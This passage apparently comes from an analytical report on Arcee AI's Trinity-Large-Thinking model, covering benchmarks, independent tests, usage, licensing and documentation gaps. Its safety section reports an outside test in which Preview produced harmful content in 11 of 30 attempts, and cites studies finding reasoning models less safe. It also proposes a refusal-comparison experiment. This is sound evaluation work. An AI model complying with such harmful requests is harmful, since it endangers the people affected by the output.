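Sirovatka and colleagues also report that Preview scored 87.2 on MMLU and 23.9 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but Arcee hasn't released either score for Thinking, so the two models can't be compared on these tests. Arcee's model card compares Preview only with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which scored higher than Preview on GPQA Diamond (69.8) and MMLU-Pro (80.5) but lower on MMLU (85.5) and AIME (19.3). The card also gives Preview's AIME score as 24.0 instead of 24.4, a difference of about a tenth of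 a problem.

There is no such series for agent tasks, since Arcee hasn't published scores for Preview or the January model on PinchBench, τ²-bench, BFCL or SWE-bench Verified. This is the biggest gap in its results, because Atkins presents Thinking mainly as a better agent than Preview, especially a more reliable one over long sessions. A few PinchBench runs with each model would have given at least a rough comparison. They wouldn't have tested very long sessions, though, because PinchBench jobs such as declining a meeting or summarising a document need few steps.

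### Why the scores don't show what reinforcement learning achieved

Thinking differs from Preview in at least three ways that could each raise its score. It reasons at length before it answers, it probably had more than ten times as much fine-tuning data, and it went through more reinforcement learning. The jump from 24.4 to 96.3 on AIME combines the effects of all three.

The January scores don't separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning either. The January model already wrote reasoning traces and had already been through some reinforcement learning, since Atkins told Interconnects that the team was "still doing more RL on it". Later gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the team also worked on fine-tuning in the last two months before the release.

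The effects also depend on each other. Fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a model to write long traces, and reinforcement learning can then make it check its work more often or continue for longer. If its score rises, part of the gain may come from better reasoning and part from writing more. The same is true of an agent that learns to rerun the tests before it finishes.

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, Arcee would need to test the model after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings. Repeating both tests with several limits on reasoning length would show how much of the gain came from extra tokens. Arcee could have run this comparison, since it must have had a fine-tuned checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. For the agent benchmarks, it would also need many runs of each version, because one lucky run on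 PinchBench can change the score by more than ten points.

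## Independent tests and use since release

Outside testers have mostly ranked Thinking lower than Arcee did in its table, but few of them repeated any of Arcee's measurements. Most used other tests, some of them newer and much harder.

### Combined scores

Independent results match Arcee's most closely on GPQA Diamond. Design for Online (2026), a directory of AI models that reproduces results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed 75.2% for Thinking in May, compared with Arcee's 76.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the two results differ by about two answers.

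In the same listing, Thinking scored 31.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. By late September 2026, its score on Artificial Analysis's own page was 11, probably because the tests had changed. That score came from version 4.3.2 of the index, which has ten parts, including command-line work, simulated office jobs and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. It doesn't include GPQA Diamond or τ²-bench, where Thinking scores well. Raschka (2026), who runs an online gallery of model architectures, keeps scores from different versions separate because a change in the score can come from the tests as well as the model.

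Even so, 11 is a poor score for a model built for agents. Four of the index's ten parts test agents directly, and Thinking earned only about a tenth of the available points across all ten. Another part, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Readers can't tell from the total whether Thinking guesses a lot, because the total combines all ten parts.

Artificial Analysis also measured Thinking's speed, at about 340 tokens per second. A 500-token answer took 8.6 seconds, including 5.9 seconds of reasoning. At that speed, Thinking would generate almost exactly 2,000 tokens in 5.9 seconds. Because that number is so round, it may be a standard assumption rather than a measurement of how long Thinking reasons. In a case study, NVIDIA attributes some of the speed of Arcee's service to custom software and to speculative decoding, in which a method that needs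 less computation drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

Vals AI's *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026) reports another low result. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, added Thinking on 4 April to its Vals Index, which combines tasks in finance, law and coding. Thinking scored 17.98%, plus or minus about four points, and ranks 61st of 67 models. Vals AI ran the test through Arcee's own service and allowed up to 80,000 output tokens, so a faulty outside host or a tight length limit is unlikely to explain the low score.

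Vals AI ran the model at a temperature of 0.3, while Arcee's model card recommends 0.45 to 0.6. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The difference probably explains little of the result, because the card's own sample agent runs at 0. If the test software didn't pass the model's earlier reasoning traces back to it, that could explain more.

Vals AI also lists a latency of almost 17 minutes. An agent's job takes many passes through the model, so the high token speeds above don't guarantee a quick result.

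### Smaller tests and missing ones

MEO Advisors (2026), a consultancy, ranked Thinking last of 22 models in June. The model answered 26 of 151 questions correctly and averaged 6,287 tokens per question. It did best on questions about framing bias (67%) and got nothing right in state tracking or in a category covering logic, mathematics and computer science.

Those zeros are hard to reconcile with Arcee's 96.3% on AIME. The consultancy's questions may be unusually difficult, but a technical fault is at least as likely, such as a length limit that cut off long answers or a program that failed to find the answer in the model's output. The test is also small, with about 15 questions per category. It is weak evidence about Thinking's ability, but it gives one of the few public figures for how much the model writes. In MEO Advisors' test, the model averaged 6,287 tokens per question and answered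 26 questions correctly, which works out to about 36,500 tokens per correct answer.

On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LM Market Cap, a site that collects model statistics, lists an Arena rating of 1380 for Thinking. The rating is meaningful only relative to other models on the same board, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Voters mostly judge chat replies, so the rating is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a forty-step task.

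YC-Bench would be a better test of that. It has a model run a start-up through a simulated year, over hundreds of turns, with early decisions affecting later results. Arcee AI's Hugging Face page for Thinking lists a result of 32,667 on the medium setting, with an asterisk but no unit. The number is probably the money the company had at the end. Readers would need the starting sum and other models' results under the same conditions to judge whether Thinking ran the business well.

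Academic researchers seem to have paid more attention to Preview than to Thinking, which no paper appears to have tested. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, a July 2026 study, tested more than two dozen models, including Preview, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Preview's results can't stand in for Thinking's, because Preview doesn't reason before it answers.

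### Thinking's place on PinchBench

Arcee and NVIDIA both advertise second place on PinchBench. Any such rank is less certain because the first version of the leaderboard ranked models by their mean score on only the tasks they had completed. A model that scored 92% on 21 tasks and never finished the other two could keep its 92%, although its score over all 23 would be 84%. Kilo later called this scoring "gameable". There is no sign that Arcee took advantage of it.

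By May 2026, Thinking wasn't in the official top ten. *PinchBench*, a set of notes published on GitHub, reproduces the list. These are some of its entries, in per cent:

| Rank | Model | Success rate used for the ranking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6 | 73.7 |
| 4 | MiMo-V2.5 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 71.0 |
| 10 | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 75.6 |

Arcee's figure of 91.9 would have put Thinking first. But Opus 4.6 has 88.9 in this list and 93.3 in Arcee's table, so the two sets of numbers must come from different runs or versions of the test. Thinking may have been missing because its best official run scored below 86.0 or because the board had no eligible run.

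The notes also mention an April ranking by another site, BenchLM, that puts Thinking first with a score of 91.9. The score matches Arcee's exactly, so BenchLM probably copied it, and it doesn't count as a second measurement.

The averages also show how steady each model is. Opus 4.6's average is almost 18 points below its ranking score, while the gap for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is less than one point. Thinking's single figure of 91.9 isn't enough to tell whether it is steady like MiMo or erratic like Opus.

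### What users have reported

Few named users have published detailed accounts of using Thinking. Design for Online's editors judged it "suited to budget-conscious agentic workflows" and gave it 8 out of 10 for value but 5.6 for intelligence. Their review fairly summarizes the model's price and test scores but doesn't describe using it for real work.

One developer found no improvement from Preview to Thinking on a small test of 25 database tasks, in which an agent writes SQL queries. Preview solved 17 and Thinking 16, while a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters solved 23. The developer wondered whether Thinking was simply Preview under a new name, but Arcee's results rule that out, since the two models are 72 points apart on AIME. This is still a rare case of someone giving both models the same agent tasks. With only 25 tasks, though, the test could easily miss a real gain of several points,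 and any program that discarded the reasoning traces would have hurt only Thinking.

The complaint still has some weight because it concerns the kind of work Arcee said it had improved. Thinking's extra training may have helped less with short database jobs than with the customer service tasks in τ²-bench.

### Billions of tokens

The usage figures look much more favourable. According to NVIDIA, Preview passed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, or about 56 billion a day. Thinking reached 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw in less than three weeks.

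NVIDIA adds that Preview became the "most-used open model in the U.S." and fourth worldwide among models in OpenRouter's OpenClaw collection. The Decoder, citing Arcee, describes it more cautiously as one of the most-used open models in the US on the platform. Neither wording makes clear whether the comparison covers American users or American models.

Preview was free on OpenRouter, so its total shows that many people were willing to use it at no cost. A free model attracts developers trying it out, but also automated jobs that nobody would pay for, and a few such jobs can produce an enormous number of tokens. Some of Thinking's use may also have been free, since LM Market Cap's entry is for a free version.

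A token count also isn't a count of finished tasks. In the 40-step session from the section on cost, Thinking writes 80,000 tokens but receives 2.34 million. NVIDIA writes that Preview's tokens were "served" and Thinking's "generated". If "generated" covers only what the model wrote, Thinking's figures represent about 30 times as many sessions as they do if it covers everything the model processed:

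| Thinking's reported tokens | Sessions, if the count includes input | Sessions, if it is output only |
|---|---|---|
| 55.2 billion on Kilo Code | About 23,000 | About 690,000 |
| 25.6 billion on OpenClaw | About 11,000 | About 320,000 |

Reasoning also raises the count, roughly doubling it over those 40 steps. The total could therefore have doubled if every Preview user had moved to Thinking and done exactly the same work. Failed attempts add as much to the total as successful ones, and an agent that keeps repeating steps without making progress adds more.

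Thinking's 80.8 billion tokens would have cost about $73,000 if all had been output, at $0.90 per million, and closer to $20,000 if nearly all had been input. These are small sums for a company that had spent $20 million on its models, although they leave out customers on Arcee's own service and on other platforms. The figures for Kilo Code and OpenClaw may also overlap, because Kilo Code sells a hosted version of OpenClaw.

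These totals don't include people who run the model themselves. As of September 2026, the Hugging Face page showed 3,978 downloads in the previous month. That is a respectable number for a model of about 800 GB, but it doesn't measure how many people use the model. One company could download the files once and serve thousands of employees, and an automated system could download them repeatedly.

### Among open-weight models in late 2026

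When Thinking came out, Atkins could argue that it was the strongest American open model on many measures. Several American competitors have appeared since. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July, Reflection followed with its 501-billion-parameter Beam, and Amazon released Ergo.

The most detailed comparison is with Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives its main specifications.

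| | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 398 billion | 975 billion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 41 billion |
| Pretraining | 17 trillion tokens of text | 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video |
| Longest context | 262,144 tokens from most hosts | Up to 1 million tokens |

Inkling's pretraining took about eight times as much computation as Trinity's, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Its developers also trained it in many different agent programs and randomly varied the tools and their format, so that it would depend less on any particular setup. Thinking depends more on the agent program it runs in, at least in how the program must return its past reasoning.

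Inkling's developers write that it isn't the strongest model available, even among open ones. On Design Arena's web development board, where people compare finished apps without knowing which model made them, Inkling tied with Claude Opus 4.6 at a score of 1257. In Arcee's own table, Trinity-Large-Thinking is 12 points behind Opus 4.6 at fixing software bugs. Inkling is therefore likely the better coding agent, but the two tests are very different and nobody has published a direct comparison. In their chart of overall ability, Inkling's developers compared it with two open models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Chinese GLM-5.2, but left out Trinity.

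The best open models are still Chinese. Hugging Face's autumn report put open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest. Thinking is now eight months old, and at release it already trailed several open Chinese models on most of Arcee's own tests. It is no longer a leading open model, though its low price and 13 billion active parameters may still make it a sensible choice for large numbers of simple jobs.

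Arcee's ambitions also seem to have become more specific. According to Dina, McQuade said in September that the company was chasing GLM Flash. Developers usually use the name Flash for their smaller and cheaper models, so he probably meant efficiency more than the top of the rankings.

### The funding round and Genesis-Science-1

Arcee had trouble raising money even after Thinking's release. In August 2026, McQuade said almost every top venture capital firm had turned the company down. The remark appears in 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report on the money problems of American open-model companies.

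Six weeks later, on 16 September, Arcee announced its Series B round, led by Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital. The other investors included Hitachi, Wipro and Microsoft's venture fund M12. Arcee didn't disclose the amount, but Dina cites a source who told Fortune it was at least $150 million. That is more than seven times what the company spent on its whole 2025 lineup, so the next model needn't be such a gamble. M12's managing partner, Michael Stewart, had said in the August report that people were starting to realise their default model might be an open one.

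On 22 July, Arcee announced that it was developing a model for scientific research with the US Department of Energy. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model in the trillion-parameter class, about two and a half times the size of Trinity Large, built on the next generation of Trinity. Arcee planned to release the model "later this year" with open weights and a technical report.

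Genesis-Science-1, or GS1, continues the work on long agent tasks that Atkins found intimidating in January. It is meant to run scientific software, repair code, recover when a calculation fails and keep a record that another researcher can check. People will approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of computing power, and the model won't have unrestricted access to the department's systems.

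The department's scientists choose the problems and judge the results, while Arcee does the training. The US Department of Energy (2026) also asked universities, companies and laboratories for scientific text and code for pretraining, and for example sessions, reinforcement learning tasks and scoring rules for post-training. This could give Arcee environments based on real research, which a company of its size would struggle to build alone. The timetable was very tight, as groups offering post-training material had to apply by 25 August and, if selected, deliver it by 14 September. Further rounds were expected every three months.

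By choosing Arcee, the department endorsed the company more than Thinking. Its description of GS1 points to Arcee's record of building open models from start to finish on short schedules, citing Trinity Large as the example. Arcee isn't the department's only supplier. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection had agreed in May to provide models to the national laboratories under the same Genesis Mission. Arcee was the first industry partner in the mission's separate programme for open-weight models.

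Arcee writes that since releasing Thinking it has concentrated on building better American open models, with GS1 as part of that work. According to NVIDIA's case study, Arcee also planned to switch to NVIDIA's Megatron software for large-scale pretraining, though the study gives no date. Neither GS1 nor a new generation of Trinity seems to have come out by early December 2026. In late September, Artificial Analysis still listed only one Arcee model, Thinking.

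## What Arcee has published and what it has withheld

At launch, Atkins wrote that developers need models they can "inspect, post-train, host, distill, and own". Anyone can do these things with Thinking's weights. But repeating or auditing the training requires much more than the weights, and Arcee has documented Thinking less fully than it documented Preview, which it called a preliminary release.

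Arcee seems not to have published a technical report on Thinking. The April and September versions of the model card cite only the February report on Preview. Plushcap's *Arcee AI Blog* lists six company posts from January to June 2026, and none of the titles announces a training report. Arcee may have since revised the February report, but the September card doesn't mention a new version.

The table lists what an outsider would need. "Not found" means the item does not appear in the February report, the model card of 2 April and 8 September, the launch post, the May post on licensing, the terms of Arcee's hosted service, or NVIDIA's case study.

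| Item | Preview | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published |
| Architecture | Published | Published |
| Pretraining data | Partly described: amounts and methods, not the text | Same as Preview |
| Fine-tuning data | Partly described: sources, filtering, coding sessions | Partly described: kinds of example only |
| Teacher models | Partly described: used but not named | Not found |
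| RL algorithm | Not found | Not found |
| Environments | Partly described: the library and one example of a check | Not found |
| Reward models | Partly described: used when a prompt has no clear answer | Not found |
| Number of post-training steps | Not found | Not found |
| Ablations of post-training | Not found | Not found |
| Test code | Not found | Partly described: one program named, for SWE-bench Verified |
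| Safety tests | Not found | Not found |

Five of the twelve items are missing for Preview and seven for Thinking. A team with enough money could rebuild the network and pretrain it on similar text, but it would have to invent most of the post-training. The missing examples and environments are a bigger obstacle than the missing algorithm, because several published algorithms would probably work, while nobody can reconstruct a dataset of perhaps 230 billion tokens from a two-line description.

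Arcee gives no reason for most of these gaps. Sirovatka and colleagues explain only that they had no time to run ablations on the changes that stabilised pretraining. Commercial interests may explain some of the rest. DatologyAI sells data curation, for example, so publishing the pretraining text would give away much of its product.

### What changed on the model card

Between April and September, Arcee AI expanded its advice on earlier reasoning, replaced the licence, changed the command that starts the model in vLLM, and added recommended sampling settings. In April, the card's only sampling settings were in sample code, so Vals AI had little guidance when it chose a lower temperature for its test that week.

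The benchmark table, the hardware details and the two lines on post-training stayed the same. After five months, the card was much more useful for running the model but had no new information about how Arcee had trained it.

### From Apache 2.0 to OpenMDW-1.1

Arcee announced the new licence on 29 May 2026 in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*. It applies to the whole Trinity family, including models already released. Arcee said it moved from Apache 2.0 because that licence was written for software and doesn't clearly cover weights, configuration files, test materials and data as one package. OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation, covers everything in a release.

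Little changes for most users, who can still modify the model, sell services based on it and use its output to train other models. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's request for approval by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, compares the two licences. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who shares a modified version to mark the changed files and pass on any notice file, while OpenMDW-1.1 requires them only to keep the licence text and the relevant notices. The new licence also places no restrictions on the model's output, which Apache 2.0 doesn't address.

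The new licence, OpenMDW-1.1, is stricter about lawsuits than Apache 2.0. If a publisher uses Thinking for customer service and then sues Arcee, claiming that the model infringes the copyright in its books, the publisher loses all its rights to use the model, unless it sued in response to a similar suit against it. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit has no such effect, and a patent suit ends only the patent licence. The difference could matter for Trinity because rights holders can't check a list of the pretraining text. Users must also clear any rights that other people may hold in the model.

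Anyone who downloaded Thinking before the change can keep using that copy under Apache 2.0. Neither licence requires Arcee to release anything more, since each covers only what a developer chooses to distribute.

The rules are much tighter for people who use Thinking through Arcee's service. Arcee's *Terms of Service* forbid using the service for benchmarking, reverse engineering or building competing models. A developer may therefore train a rival model on answers from a downloaded copy of Thinking, but not on answers from Arcee's servers. Read literally, the terms would also rule out tests like the one Vals AI ran through the service, unless Arcee had agreed to them. Arcee may use customers' inputs and outputs to train its models, except for confidential personal information.

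Other hosts can add their own rules. DigitalOcean's (2026) terms for Trinity Large ban military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Those terms date from the day before Thinking came out, so DigitalOcean probably wrote them for Preview. Arcee's licence does not limit what people can use the model for.

### Refusals, misuse and monitoring

None of the documents behind the disclosure table describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, testing it for misuse or monitoring what its agents do. Arcee may have done such work and described it elsewhere, such as in its developer documentation or in interviews. Trinity-Large-Thinking probably refuses some requests anyway, because public instruction data and answers from teacher models often contain refusals.

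The closest thing to a safety statement is a sentence in the terms of service, where Arcee AI writes that it is constantly working to make its models more accurate, reliable, safe and beneficial. The terms also let the company use inputs and outputs "for the protection of others". That would permit monitoring, but the terms don't describe any. They ban high-risk automated decisions in areas such as health, credit and law, and make whoever builds an agent responsible for it.

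These terms don't seem to have been written with agents in mind. One clause forbids using automated means to access the service and collect content without written permission, even though Arcee promotes the model mainly for agents. Arcee also can't enforce the terms on a downloaded copy, where the operator has to do all the monitoring.

Failure First's *Arcee AI Trinity Safety Assessment and EU Compliance* appears to be the only outside safety test of Trinity Large with a published result. It reports that 11 of 30 attempts (36.7%) to make Preview produce harmful content succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 54%. Failure First also describes Preview as a 24-billion-parameter model, so it may have tested a different model.

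Failure First links the result to companies that remove safety training when they fine-tune other developers' models, but Arcee pretrained Trinity Large itself. The site also uses its research to promote commercial services. For these reasons, the figure is weak evidence about Preview and even weaker evidence about Thinking.

The results of even a good test of Preview might not apply to Thinking. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that the tendency to refuse or comply was stable within model families. But *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning models were often less safe than matched models with ordinary instruction training. They could be more toxic, reveal private information more readily, or refuse the wrong requests. Thinking had much more post-training than Preview, so its behaviour could differ in either direction.

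### Olmo 3, INTELLECT-3 and Inkling

Ai2's Olmo 3 and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 are both much better documented.

| Item | Olmo 3 | INTELLECT-3 | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Published |
| Pretraining data | Published | Not Prime Intellect's to publish: training started from a Chinese base model | Partly described |
| Fine-tuning data | Published | Mostly public datasets | Partly described |
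| RL algorithm | Published | Published | Not found |
| RL tasks or environments | Published | Published | Not found |

*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully reasoning traces reflect a model's actual reasoning, describes the two Olmo models it tested as fully open, with public data, code and weights. Researchers can therefore work out what resources each stage of training used and what it achieved. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that post-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours after the fine-tuning it shared with the ordinary instruct model, compared with 7,100 for the instruct model. It also used 17 times as much energy.

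Reinforcement learning raised the scores of both sizes of Olmo 3, by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Arcee has not published a comparison of Trinity-Large-Thinking before and after reinforcement learning.

Ai2 is a non-profit institute and can publish everything without losing customers. INTELLECT-3 is a fairer comparison because Prime Intellect is a company and worked on Trinity Large. But a public recipe can bring Prime Intellect customers for computing power, whereas Arcee sells access to its models and so has more to gain from keeping its recipe private.

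Inkling is closer to Thinking in how much was disclosed than these two are. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights but described the pretraining data only by amount and type. It explained how it varied the agent programs and tools during training, whereas Arcee hasn't said which agent programs it used for Thinking. Knowing them would help developers predict where the model will work well.

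### What the four checkpoints can show

Releasing TrueBase and Base makes up for some of the missing documentation. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* praises Arcee for releasing base models like TrueBase, and VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* suggests that regulated companies could use TrueBase for audits.

An audit could check, for example, whether Thinking had been trained on the AIME 2025 problems before it was tested on them. Researchers would give each checkpoint the first half of every problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If TrueBase can do this, the problem was almost certainly in the first 10 trillion training tokens. If only Thinking can, the problem probably came from post-training. A failure wouldn't prove that the problem was absent, because models don't memorise everything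 they train on.

Comparing the weights could also show whether Arcee trained Thinking from Preview or directly from Base. If it started from Preview, most of the changes that turned Base into Preview should also be present in Thinking. Researchers could also compare the routers, which have only about 42 million parameters. If they are identical in Base and Thinking, Arcee must have frozen them during post-training. This matters because changes in routing can destabilise reinforcement learning.

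The most useful experiment would be a safety comparison of Preview and Thinking:

1. Collect 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.
2. Run both models from downloaded weights, which avoids the ban on benchmarking Arcee's service.
3. Record how often each model complies with the harmful requests and refuses the harmless ones. Use several judges, because *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that results for borderline answers depend heavily on the judge.
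4. Repeat part of the test with tools. In the subscription example, a customer could ask to cancel somebody else's plan, and the test would record whether the model calls the cancellation tool.

With 400 requests of each kind, a difference of about seven percentage points between the models would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 30 requests, as in Failure First's test, the difference would have to be about 25 points to be equally unlikely.

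Researchers could also measure how far Thinking has moved from Preview. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* uses KL divergence for this, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is Thinking's probability for each possible continuation and q is Preview's. Suppose Preview would refuse a request 90% of the time and comply 10% of the time, while Thinking would refuse 60% and comply 40%. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be 0 if the models behaved identically. The study found that larger shifts often accompanied larger losses in safety. For Thinking, researchers would need to average over many reasoning traces, since the model always writes one before it answers.

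This experiment could show that Thinking is safer or less safe than Preview, but not which part of its post-training was responsible. Researchers also can't tell from the weights which teacher models Arcee used, how many rollouts it ran or whether its scoring rules rewarded bad behaviour. Ai2 has also released Olmo 3 checkpoints taken between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Arcee hasn't done this for Thinking.
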